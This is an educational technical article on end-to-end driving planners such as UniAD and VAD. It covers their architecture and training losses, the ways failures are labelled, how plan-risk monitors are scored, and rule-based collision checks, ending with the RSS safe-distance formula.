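# Monitoring end-to-end driving planners and tracing their failures

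## What an end-to-end planner is and why its plans are hard to audit

An end-to-end driving planner is a neural network that turns camera images into the path a car will follow over the next few seconds. Engineers train the whole network at once, mostly on recordings of human driving, instead of writing separate programs to find other road users, predict their movements and choose a path between them. The network outputs a plan, which is a short list of future positions called waypoints, and an ordinary controller steers and brakes to follow them.

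Researchers have taken two approaches to unsafe plans. One is to build a monitor, a separate check that scores each plan for risk and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The other is to diagnose the failure by finding which part of the image or network produced the bad plan. Both depend on how the planner turns camera images into waypoints.

Planners of this kind already drive on public roads. In September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve launched robotaxis in London that run on Wayve's software, an end-to-end network that works mainly from camera images. Tesla takes a similar camera-based approach. Outside researchers cannot inspect these companies' networks, so most published work on monitoring uses research planners and public data.

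### One frame through the planner

Two research planners appear often in this literature. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, and *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster relative of the same name. Both teams used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, in which six cameras cover the full circle around the car.

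For one moment of such a recording, VAD's image network converts the six pictures, along with those from the previous two seconds, into numerical features. A second stage projects these onto a top-down grid of 200 by 200 cells, each holding 256 numbers, called the bird's-eye-view features. They put all six cameras into one coordinate frame. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this makes lanes, drivable area and other road users easier to relate to each other than they are in raw images. The cells hold whatever values lowered the training losses, without labels such as "car" or "kerb".

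The next stage uses tokens, which the papers usually call queries. Each token is a vector that stands for one thing. VAD has 300 tokens for agents (other road users) and another set for 100 map elements. Each token collects information from the grid through attention, which compares one vector with many others and blends in the contents of the best matches. Small decoders then turn each agent token into a position, a class, a heading and several possible future paths, each with a probability. Other decoders turn the map tokens into lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings.

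One more token represents the plan of the ego vehicle, the car under control. It attends first to the agent tokens and then to the map tokens. A small network takes the two results (256 numbers each), a navigation command (left, right or straight on) and, optionally, the ego state (the car's speed, acceleration and recent motion). It outputs six waypoints, one for every half second over three seconds. The full-size VAD produces 4.5 plans a second on a single graphics card, and a lighter version produces 16.8.

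UniAD has more stages. It tracks agents from frame to frame, forecasts their movements jointly and predicts which patches of road they will occupy. Its planning token also attends to the bird's-eye-view features just before the network outputs waypoints. An optimiser with no learned parameters then shifts the waypoints to minimise a cost function that penalises distance from the network's original plan and closeness to patches that UniAD predicts other agents will occupy. Anyone auditing UniAD therefore has two plans to record for every frame, one from before the shift and one from after.

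### Other designs, and the stack they replace

Some planners decode no objects. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built one at NVIDIA that uses up to three cameras. Their network compresses each image into a single vector, combines it with the navigation command and the car's current speed, acceleration and jerk, and outputs 15 waypoints over three seconds. The design is simple and fast, but it gives a checker no list of agents to compare with the plan. Intermediate tasks also seem to improve the plan itself. UniAD's average collision rate on nuScenes was 0.77% when Hu and colleagues reduced it to the planning task alone, compared with 0.43% with all the tasks.

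Another family scores many candidate paths and picks one. *VADv2* (Jiang and colleagues) assigns a probability to every path in a fixed vocabulary of plans. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes three more planners of this kind. Hydra-MDP also selects from a fixed vocabulary, GTRS adds candidates from a generative model, and iPad starts with a small set of proposals and refines them in rounds. Planners like these typically predict quality scores for each candidate, such as for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. An auditor can inspect these scores, but they come from the same network as the path and can share its mistakes.

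A vision-language-action model is a language model that accepts images and has been trained to output a path as well as text. It can write an explanation alongside its plan, but the explanation may be unrelated to how the model produced the plan.

The older alternative to these designs is the modular stack. One program detects objects, another predicts their movement and a third plans. Each passes its result to the next in a fixed format, such as a list of boxes with positions and speeds. Engineers can test each program separately. They can run the detector on labelled images and count the pedestrians it misses, or give the planning program a perfect object list and check that the car brakes. After an incident, they can replay the log and find the first program that passed on a wrong value.

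The drawbacks of modular designs explain why the field moved to end-to-end planners. Hu and colleagues list information lost between modules and errors that accumulate along the chain. Jiang and colleagues add that a planning module without access to the sensor data cannot recognise or repair a detection error. The end-to-end design addresses these problems but gives up the handovers between modules. Motzkus and Bernhard describe debugging such a system as repeated rounds of data collection and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

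### The object list and the plan

UniAD and VAD display boxes, lanes and predicted paths, but this display should not be treated as the interface of a modular stack. A cyclist's presence in the object list does not prove that the plan took the cyclist into account.

A planner may detect an agent correctly without taking it into account in the plan. Hu and colleagues explain in their supplement that UniAD's modules pass on tokens and bird's-eye-view features, whereas a conventional forecasting module would receive finished boxes. In VAD, the box and the plan separately draw on the same agent token. The decoded position also feeds into the planning step as a hint about where the agent is, but all other information about the agent reaches the planner as part of the token's vector. A correct box therefore shows that the token contains enough information to draw a box, but not that the planning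 token gave that agent any weight.

UniAD's plan can also respond to objects missing from the object list, because its planning token has its own route to the bird's-eye-view features. Hu and colleagues report a case in which the planned path stays reasonable although the tracker gets an agent's heading badly wrong or misses an object. They count this as a strength, and it is one for driving, but it means an auditor cannot take a missing box as proof that the plan ignored the object. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes PARA-Drive as fully parallel, and in planners with a parallel layout the plan is not computed from the object list.

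VAD's ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, suggests that the agents may matter little on this dataset. When the planning token could not attend to the agent tokens, the average collision rate was 0.26%, compared with 0.22% for the complete planner. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the interaction matters, but the validation set has only about 5,000 usable frames, so the difference amounts to a few plans. Blocking this attention had a clearer effect on the average distance from the human path, which rose from 0.72 m to 0.82 m.

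### What training rewards

VAD's training minimises a weighted sum of six losses. Two of them train the map and the motion forecasts, and the other four shape the plan. The imitation loss measures how far the plan lies from the path the human driver took:

$$L_{\text{imi}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert V_t-\hat V_t\rVert_1$$

Here $V_t$ is the human's position at step $t$, $\hat V_t$ is the planned waypoint and $T$ is the number of steps. The formula does not account for danger. At a crossing, a plan that stops two metres before the human's stopping point incurs the same penalty as one that stops two metres past it, among the pedestrians. The formula also penalises any sensible path that the human did not take.

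The collision loss is there to supply what imitation lacks:

$$L_{\text{col}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i\in\{X,Y\}}\max(0,\ \delta_i-d_i^{\,t})$$

At each step, $d_i^{\,t}$ is the distance to the closest agent in direction $i$, and $\delta_i$ is a safety distance, which Jiang and colleagues set to 1.5 m sideways and 3 m lengthways. An agent two metres ahead of a waypoint adds a penalty of one metre, and one four metres ahead adds nothing. Of the two remaining losses, one penalises waypoints within a metre of the road boundary and the other penalises driving at an angle to the lane.

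VAD's collision loss does not depend on speed, so a three-metre gap counts the same at walking pace as on a fast road. The loss uses distances only to agents that VAD itself predicts with a confidence of at least 0.5, so an agent that the detector misses adds nothing to the penalty. All three safety losses apply only during training. While the car is driving, VAD does not recompute the distances or reject plans that violate the safety constraints.

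UniAD's results are direct evidence that a planner can become safer while driving less like a human. Hu and colleagues added three components to the planner in turn: attention to the bird's-eye-view features, a collision loss and the final optimiser. With all three, the collision rate at three seconds fell from 1.64% to 1.05%, while the distance from the human path grew from 1.71 m to 1.81 m. They reasonably preferred this version, but a ranking by path error alone would have put it last.

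### The ego-state shortcut

Most cars' motion changes little over three seconds, so current speed and acceleration largely predict the path a human driver will take. A planner can therefore score well on recorded driving while making little use of its cameras.

Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, demonstrated this with a small network that had no cameras. It predicted the path from past positions, speed and similar signals, with an average error about 20% lower than that of planners with full perception, although those planners had lower collision rates. Later that year, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, reported that a network given only ego state matched the leading planners on both measures. They attributed this largely to nuScenes, whose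 scenes are simple enough that planners learn to underuse perception. Adding ego state to VAD's inputs lowers its average error from 0.72 m to 0.37 m and its collision rate from 0.22% to 0.14%.

These results are from 2023 and cover one dataset, and researchers have since tried several ways around the problem. Jiang and colleagues had already switched ego state off for their main comparison. This is harder than it sounds because vehicle signals can enter a network at more than one point. To remove them from UniAD and VAD, Li and colleagues also had to disable a setting that fed them into the bird's-eye-view features. Naumann and colleagues deliberately left motion history out of their planner but kept the current speed, acceleration and jerk. The NAVSIM benchmark changes the data instead, using scenes in which the driver's intention changes and continuing the past motion gives the wrong path.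 *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) reviews more recent work in which researchers attribute part of the shortcut to mixing ego state into the network too early, and so mix it in later.

For an auditor, the shortcut means that a good plan is weak evidence of good perception. On an empty road, a network that ignores the images and holds the car's speed produces the same six waypoints as one that uses the images to check that the road is clear. Their plans differ only when the car needs to react, such as when someone steps off the pavement.

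### Recorded driving and simulated driving

The error and collision figures so far come from open-loop tests. The planner receives recorded images and outputs a plan, which researchers compare with the recording but never carry out. At the next frame the car is where the human drove it, however bad the previous plan was, and other road users follow their recorded paths without reacting.

In a closed-loop test the plan moves the car, so errors in the plan change what the cameras record next. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle in the simulator NeuroNCAP. The planner outputs a plan. A controller and a model of the vehicle's motion then advance the car, and a neural renderer trained on real recordings generates the camera images for the new position, which the planner uses to make its next plan.

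The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same planner. UniAD's average collision rate is 0.31% on nuScenes recordings, but Xiong and colleagues measured 63.9% in NeuroNCAP. NeuroNCAP deliberately stages dangerous encounters, with an obstacle in the road or a vehicle approaching from the side or head-on, so feedback alone does not explain the gap. Still, the gap shows that a low collision rate on ordinary recordings is little evidence of how a planner will handle emergencies.

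Naumann and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, since they changed only the amount of training data. Open-loop error kept falling as the data grew to 8,192 hours of driving. In a simulator, on two highway routes with hardly any traffic, the average distance before the car left the drivable area stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at around one kilometre. Neither more varied training images nor a larger planning network helped. They attribute this partly to small errors that take the car to positions human drivers rarely occupy, so the training data holds few examples of how to recover. They did not test on a real vehicle.

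### One component acts, another checks

If a planner's training does not guarantee safe plans, something else has to check them. Xiong and colleagues use a standard safety engineering pattern from Koopman and Wagner (2016), in which an actuator performs the main function, here planning, and a monitor runs an acceptance test on the result. Another component, such as a rule that brakes the car to a standstill, handles the response to an alarm. An end-to-end planner does not have this division built in, and it outputs a path without an estimate of that path's collision risk.

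A monitor is attractive because recognising a bad plan is much easier than finding a good one. Teams can also train or replace the monitor without changing the planner.

How separate a monitor is from the planner depends on its inputs. A monitor that uses the planner's internal features, meaning any numbers from inside the network, gets rich information for almost no extra computation. But if the bird's-eye-view features carry no trace of a pedestrian, a monitor that relies only on those features can't detect the pedestrian either. A monitor with its own sensors and detector avoids this failure but takes more resources to run. Most published monitors for research planners are closer to the first type.

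### How to score a monitor

Suppose a monitor has scored ten plans, and three of them count as failures under the failure label, the rule used afterwards to determine whether a plan failed. The table lists the plans from highest score to lowest. In each row, the last two columns give precision and recall for an alarm threshold just low enough to include that plan.

| Plan | Monitor's score | Failure? | Precision | Recall |
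|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.90 | no | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.80 | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.65 | no | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| E | 0.55 | no | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| F | 0.40 | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| G | 0.30 | no | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| H | 0.20 | no | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| I | 0.10 | no | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| J | 0.05 | no | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were real failures, and recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm. With the threshold at 0.75, the monitor flags A, B and C. Two of these are real failures, out of three in total, so precision and recall are both 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also catches F, the remaining failure, which raises recall to 1, but it adds two false alarms, so precision drops to 0.50.

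Two other measures summarise the whole ranking without fixing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen non-failure. The three failures and seven non-failures form 21 pairs, and the failure scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. Random scoring would give 0.5. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each row where a new failure appears (1.00, 0.67 and 0.50), which is 0.72. Random scoring would give about 0.30, the share of failures in the data.

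Real failures are rarer than three in ten, which lowers average precision but not AUROC. If the table held ten copies of every safe plan and the same three failures, AUROC would stay at 0.81, but average precision would fall to 0.42, because ten false alarms would come before plan C and another twenty before plan F. On a road, where safe plans vastly outnumber unsafe ones, a monitor can have a respectable AUROC even though nearly all its alarms are false. Xiong and colleagues therefore also report precision at fixed levels of recall, such as the precision when a monitor has caught half of all collisions. They compute their error margins by resampling whole scenes, since neighbouring frames of one scene are close to duplicates and treating them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

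Average precision has to be read against the share of plans that are failures, because random guessing scores about that share. Under the collision label that Xiong and colleagues apply to nuScenes, 8.1% of UniAD's plans are failures. In their NeuroNCAP test, the share is 50.4%. Advani and colleagues, who also count plans that stray more than two metres from the human path on average, label 31.4% of VAD's plans as failures. An average precision of 0.40 would be about five times better than guessing in the first case, worse than guessing in the second and only slightly better in the third.

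## Deciding what counts as a failure

The failure label determines what a monitor learns in training and which alarms count as correct in testing. Advani and colleagues applied several labels to the same planner, VAD, on nuScenes. The label already mentioned, a collision or an average of more than 2 m from the human path, marked 31.37% of frames as failures. A label based on contact with the road boundary marked only 15.26%, and one based on coming within a metre of another road user marked 12.78%.

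### Distance from the human path

The most common failure label uses the average displacement error (ADE), the mean straight-line distance between the planned waypoints and the human driver's positions at the same moments. A plan counts as a failure if its ADE exceeds 2 m.

ADE mixes errors in where the car goes with errors in when it gets there. Advani and colleagues separate them by measuring the error along the human's path and at right angles to it. Their cross-track label applies to plans that are more than 1 m off sideways at three seconds, and excludes frames where the car is almost stationary. At three seconds, VAD's plan is more than 1 m off along the path in 79.2% of frames but that far off sideways in only 31.5%, so it differs from the human drivers mostly in speed.

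A third label compares the direction of travel over the final second of the plan with the human's direction and marks differences above 10 degrees. Using a whole second makes the label less sensitive to noise in a single waypoint.

### Contact and near-contact

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a plan as a failure if the car's footprint at any waypoint intersects an obstacle's annotated box at that moment. Advani and colleagues count a collision only if the human driver's own path is collision-free.

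Checking only the last waypoint for collisions can miss overlaps earlier in the plan. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports how often plans in the simulator HUGSIM overlapped another agent at each waypoint. The rate rose from 1.2% at the first waypoint to 8.2% at 2.5 seconds, then fell to 3.5% at the last. Checking every waypoint can still miss overlaps between them, because a car at 15 m/s covers 7.5 m in the half second from one waypoint to the next, nearly twice its own length.

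A plan gets the clearance label if the car's footprint comes within 1 m of another vehicle or a pedestrian at any of the six waypoints. Xiong and colleagues similarly count a plan as a failure if UniAD's collision loss, with a safety distance of 1 m, is positive. They ignore the size of the loss because, like VAD's collision loss, it doesn't account for speed.

Xiong and colleagues' rule marks 7.69% of VAD's plans, compared with 12.78% for the clearance label, so "within one metre" is not a full definition. Their rule should mark more plans, because it includes all annotated objects and uses boxes aligned with the coordinate axes, which take up more room than boxes turned to fit each vehicle. The gap probably comes from how each team applies the margin and which frames it scores.

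Excluding frames can also hide failures. Xiong and colleagues exclude 1,369 of the 6,019 validation frames for UniAD because the planner tracked no vehicle in them. Many of these frames may show empty roads, but a frame in which UniAD missed the only car would also be excluded.

To check for boundary contact, Advani and colleagues place the car's planned footprint on the nuScenes map. The plan fails if this footprint touches the edge of the mapped road at a moment when the car's footprint under the human driver does not.

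### Crashes in simulation

In a closed-loop test, the label can be the crash itself. *EvoEye* (2026) defines it for each moment $\tau_t$ of a simulated drive:

$$y_t = \mathbf{1}\left[\,0 < \tau_{\text{col}}-\tau_t \le H\,\right]$$

Here $\tau_{\text{col}}$ is the time of the first collision and $H$ is the warning horizon in seconds. The label is 1 if a collision follows within the horizon and 0 otherwise. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) similarly labels the period before serious failures in the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive.

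This label depends on when a plan is made rather than on the plan itself, so it marks every plan in the last $H$ seconds before a crash, including a sensible attempt to brake after an earlier mistake. It also counts a dangerous plan as safe if the next plan corrects it. Xiong and colleagues avoid this in NeuroNCAP by applying their nuScenes rule to the simulated agents. The 50.4% failure share given earlier is therefore a share of plans, not of runs that ended in a crash.

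### NAVSIM's sub-scores

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, score a plan on several criteria. They simulate it for four seconds in a simplified top-down version of the recorded scene, with a controller steering a model of the car. Other road users repeat their recorded movements. The total score is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

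- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- **DAC (drivable area compliance)** is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- **TTC (time to collision)** is 0 if, at any step, the car would hit another vehicle within a set time by holding its speed and heading.
- **EP (ego progress)** compares the distance covered along the route with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
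- **C (comfort)** checks acceleration and jerk against fixed limits.

NAVSIM's yes-or-no sub-scores can be used directly as failure labels. UniAD scores 91.9% on drivable area and 92.9% on time to collision, so these labels would mark 8.1% and 7.1% of its plans as failures. These rates don't represent everyday driving, because NAVSIM selects harder scenes. The total score makes a worse label because it also penalises harmless slowness. Human drivers score only 94.8 out of 100, mainly because they lose points on progress.

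*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version of NAVSIM, which adds rules on traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the default limits. Travelling 2 m in an oncoming lane within one second halves the direction score, and 6 m reduces it to zero. The car fails lane keeping if it stays more than 0.5 m from the route's centreline for two seconds outside intersections.

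The new version ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, so a plan can briefly enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, as the human did, without counting as a failure. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this exemption can hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe.

### Human ratings

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings as an alternative to geometric rules. The Waymo dataset contains 4,021 segments of rare situations, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. For a critical moment in a segment, trained raters chose three possible five-second paths and scored each from 0 to 10.

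Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. A path needs at least 6 to count as safe and feasible, so a score below 6 is a natural label for failure. But that threshold is lenient, because a path with a single safety fault can still score 8.

A new plan gets its score from the rated paths near it. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the plan receives a path's full rating if it lies within 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthways at three seconds. At five seconds the limits are 1.8 m and 7.2 m. All of them shrink at lower speeds, to half size below 1.4 m/s. Outside the limits, the score falls to

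$$s\times 0.1^{\,r-1}$$

where $s$ is the path's rating and $r$ is the error divided by its limit, using whichever direction gives the larger ratio. The final score takes the best match at each time, averages the two times and cannot fall below 4. A plan far from all three paths therefore scores 4 even if it is safe and the raters simply did not consider it.

### One plan under every label

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s on a straight road towards a queue at a red light. The human driver holds that speed for two seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². The plan is to brake immediately at a gentle 2 m/s². Its six waypoints are 0.25, 1, 2.25, 4, 5.75 and 7 m behind the human's positions at the same times. In the recording, another car follows 6 m behind the human throughout.

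| Label | Early-braking plan | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
| ADE above 2 m | 3.4 m | yes |
| Sideways error above 1 m | 0 m | no |
| Final heading off by more than 10° | 0° | no |
| Overlap with an agent | the following car overlaps by 1 m at three seconds | yes |
| Agent within 1 m | the same car | yes |
| Boundary contact | none | no |
| Crash in simulation | none, if the simulated driver behind slows down | no |
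| NAVSIM sub-scores | progress 0.75, full marks otherwise | no |
| Waymo rating below 6 | 4.7 | yes |

NAVSIM does not count a collision against a car that is hit from behind. If NAVSIM's reference planner covers 32 m in four seconds, as the human does, the plan, which covers 24 m, gets a progress score of 0.75 and a total score of 0.90.

If the closest rated path is the human's, with 10 points, the plan's Waymo score is 4.7, the average of its scores at three and five seconds. At three seconds, the 7 m gap is well outside the 3.8 m limit for this speed, so the score is 1.4. At five seconds, both cars have stopped 7.5 m apart, just over the 6.8 m limit, so the score is 8.0. If the raters had included a similar early-braking path and deducted one point for unnecessary braking, the same plan would have scored 9.

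### Disagreement with a human is not danger

The early-braking plan is 3.4 m from the human path on average and leaves more room before the queue. The opposite error is more serious. A plan that matches the human's speed but drifts steadily sideways until it is 0.9 m off the human path passes all three human-path labels. If the human passed a parked van on that side with 0.8 m to spare, the plan would hit it.

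In practice, a plan's distance from the human path can be a poor guide to how well the planner drives. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* tested the planner VaVAM in the HUGSIM simulator and found that its plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (median 1.2 m) than in runs it completed (median 2.0 m). Cao and colleagues found almost no correlation between average displacement error (ADE) and closed-loop scores across 83 planners. In the Waymo challenge, one entry had one of the lowest displacement errors but a lower human-rating score than most other entries.

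Collision scores do not necessarily predict closed-loop performance either. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results for eight planners. The rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.83 for progress but 0.45 for at-fault collisions. This is weak evidence against collision labels, because the driving score also penalises slow driving and the study ranks whole planners, whereas a monitor has to identify individual dangerous plans.

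### Recorded road users do not react

The overlap in the worked example occurs because the following car repeats a movement that suited the human's driving. A real driver would probably have slowed down.

Replaying a recording can also make an unsafe plan look safe. Suppose another driver waited at a junction because the human driving the recording vehicle went first. If the planner hesitates instead, the other car still waits as it did in the recording, although a real driver might have pulled out.

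In NAVSIM's second version, other vehicles respond to the car under test, while pedestrians still follow their recorded movements. Dauner and colleagues found that adding reactive vehicles to their closed-loop simulation had little effect on how well NAVSIM scores matched the simulation's results. This finding is about planners' average scores, so individual plans could still be mislabeled.

As *LaWanle* (2026) points out, even this second version never shows the planner a view that its own plan produced. Closed-loop labels avoid this problem, but they also depend on things other than the plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists the controller, the simulator's physics, and chance, any of which could contribute to a crash that is labeled as the plan's failure.

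### Recognising turns instead of failures

With some labels, a monitor can also score well by identifying the type of manoeuvre. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Advani and colleagues found that a monitor given only the navigation command reached an AUROC of 0.795 on the heading label. Monitors with more information scored above 0.9, but within sharp curves, where most heading failures occur, all the monitors performed close to chance.

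A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose that of 1,000 frames, 800 show straight driving and include 16 failures, and 200 show turns and include 100 failures. A monitor that gives every turn the same high score and every straight frame the same low score reaches an AUROC of 0.87. Within the turns its AUROC is 0.5, because failed turns get the same score as successful ones.

The command may also contain information about the future. Dauner and colleagues note that most planners tested on nuScenes receive a command derived from where the human driver's path ended. NAVSIM derives it from the lane layout instead.

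The cross-track label has a milder version of the same problem. The share of cases it counts as failures rises from 24.7% on nearly straight paths to 52.5% on sharp curves, where the best AUROC falls to about 0.70. Reporting results separately for straight driving and turns shows the effect.

### What speaks for each label

ADE needs only the human's recorded path, so a team can compute it for any log without bounding boxes or a map. It is better suited to selecting recordings for review than to triggering the brakes. The cross-track label excludes timing differences but still catches swerves and badly followed bends. The heading label identifies wrong turns if researchers assess it during turns.

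Overlap and clearance are better choices for a monitor that will brake the car, since they measure contact with real road users. Overlap is closer to harm. Clearance also catches near misses, though it can count normal driving on narrow streets as a failure. Checking for boundary contact catches failures that involve no other road user, but it needs an accurate map, and Xu and colleagues point out that partly leaving the road can be the right response to an emergency.

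NAVSIM's sub-scores take fault into account and separate types of failure. But like other labels based on annotated boxes, they are hard to apply to obstacles such as a flock of birds. Human raters can judge such cases, but Xu and colleagues have released ratings only for the 479 validation segments, which is little data for training a monitor.

Of these labels, only a simulated crash reflects both other drivers' reactions and the planner's later corrections. Advani and colleagues describe their contact labels as proxies for closed-loop safety. A reasonable approach is to train the monitor on overlap or clearance, then test whether it also predicts simulated crashes.

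## Checking a plan with explicit rules

The simplest monitor applies an overlap label in advance. While the car is driving, the future positions of other road users are unknown, so the monitor uses the planner's own predictions of them. Xiong and colleagues built such a check for the end-to-end planners UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, and tested it on nuScenes recordings.

### Boxes around predicted paths

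For each plan, the check goes through four steps:

1. List the agents that the planner has detected. For UniAD these are the agents its tracker follows, and for the other planners they are detections with a confidence of at least 0.5.
2. Take the most probable of each agent's predicted paths.
3. At each of the six waypoints, place a box of the agent's size at its predicted position, and a box of 4.08 by 1.85 m for the ego vehicle at its planned position, pointing along the plan.
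4. Measure any overlap after allowing a safety margin of 1 m, and add up the overlaps across agents and waypoints. The total is the risk score.

Suppose another car is driving alongside the ego vehicle. Both are 1.8 m wide, and their centres are 2.5 m apart sideways. The gap between them is 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7 m, so the check flags the plan. If the planner places the other car 0.5 m too far away, the gap appears to be 1.2 m, and the plan passes with a score of zero, as it would on an empty road.

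Errors of this size are easy to overlook because Xiong and colleagues, following the nuScenes benchmark, count an object as detected if the planner places its centre within 2 m of the true position. An agent can therefore count as detected even when the error in its position is large enough to reverse the result.

The check takes only a few lines of code, but it depends on interpreting the planner's output correctly. Some planners express a predicted path as offsets from the agent's current position and others as steps from one waypoint to the next. Xiong and colleagues tested their interpretation of the output by replacing the predictions with the agents' true future boxes and using the ego vehicle's true heading. The rule then reproduced the failure label on every validation frame, so its mistakes in normal use come from what the planner detected and predicted. For example, when the ego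 vehicle is stationary, UniAD sometimes detects it as another car, which gave 22 safe plans a non-zero score.

### Adding up several predicted paths

The basic check discards all but one of each agent's predicted paths. The probabilistic version keeps all six. It surrounds each predicted position with a bell-shaped spread of possible positions and weights it by the probability $\pi_m$ of that path:

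$$p_{a,k}(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{6}\pi_m\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\ \hat\tau_{a,k,m},\ k\sigma_0 I\right)$$

Here $\hat\tau_{a,k,m}$ is the position of agent $a$ at waypoint $k$ on path $m$. Xiong and colleagues set $\sigma_0$ to 0.856 m², so the standard deviation grows from 0.93 m at the first waypoint to 2.27 m at the sixth. The collision probability $P_{a,k}$ is the share of this distribution that falls inside the ego vehicle's footprint. The monitor then combines all agents and waypoints:

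$$P=1-\prod_{k}\prod_{a}\left(1-P_{a,k}\right)$$

For the car alongside, with a single predicted path 2.5 m away, this gives 4% at the first waypoint, 11% at the last and 47% overall. At 3.0 m the overall score is 33%, so the half-metre error now lowers the score instead of reducing it to zero.

The product treats the collision risk at each waypoint as independent, although a car that is keeping its distance after one second will most likely still be doing so half a second later. The risks from harmless traffic therefore add up, so with one car 3.0 m away on each side, the total is 56%, higher than for the single car that is actually too close.

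### Precise on half the failures, blind on the rest

The table gives the results on the nuScenes validation recordings, where random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.08.

| Planner | Check | AUROC | Average precision | Precision at 30% recall | Precision at 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | rule | 0.79 | 0.37 | 57% | 19% |
| UniAD | probabilistic | 0.76 | 0.17 | 20% | 17% |
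| VAD | rule | 0.72 | 0.38 | 72% | 11% |
| VAD | probabilistic | 0.71 | 0.19 | 18% | 14% |
| GenAD | rule | 0.77 | 0.44 | 71% | 15% |
| GenAD | probabilistic | 0.73 | 0.15 | 16% | 15% |
| SparseDrive | rule | 0.78 | 0.48 | 77% | 15% |
| SparseDrive | probabilistic | 0.76 | 0.17 | 18% | 16% |

The simple rule is usually right when it raises an alarm, but it gives a non-zero score to only 45% to 61% of the collisions.

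A made-up example shows why precision then falls sharply. Of 1,000 plans, 80 are failures. The rule gives 60 plans a non-zero score, and 40 of those are failures. The other 40 failures are among the 940 plans that score zero. Catching 70% of all failures means finding 16 more, which takes about 376 further alarms if plans are picked at random from the 940. Precision falls from 67% to 13%. The situation is worse in a car, because a threshold can't separate plans with the same score, so the engineer can only stop at 40 failures or flag every plan.

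The probabilistic check has no such block of ties, yet its average precision is at most half the rule's, probably in part because its score accumulates over agents and waypoints. When Xiong and colleagues used only the highest position density at any waypoint on UniAD, keeping the same shape of spread, average precision rose from 0.19 to 0.23. Ranking plans by their smallest predicted gap does not help much either. A version that combined five retrained copies of the planner reached 0.17 on UniAD and 0.21 on VAD. These scores separate plans more finely than the rule does, but they cannot correct for boxes in the wrong place.

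### Safe distances that depend on speed

Both checks also rely on the planner's forecast of what other drivers will do. If the ego vehicle follows another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 10 m, and the planner predicts that both will hold their speed, the plan passes the simple rule. But the gap would disappear if the front car braked hard.

A fixed time gap is a crude remedy. One baseline in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) sounds an alarm if any road user is inside a region that extends two seconds of travel ahead of the bumper, which is 30 m at this speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) instead derives the distance from how cars brake. The authors, who work at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises the legal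 duty of care, under which a driver must allow for reasonable mistakes by others, but not for everything that is physically possible.

For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

The rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time $\rho$ if it accelerates at the highest allowed rate $a$ throughout. The third is the rear car's stopping distance when it brakes at only $b_{\min}$, and the last is the front car's stopping distance when it brakes at $b_{\max}$, the model's upper limit for reasonable braking. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

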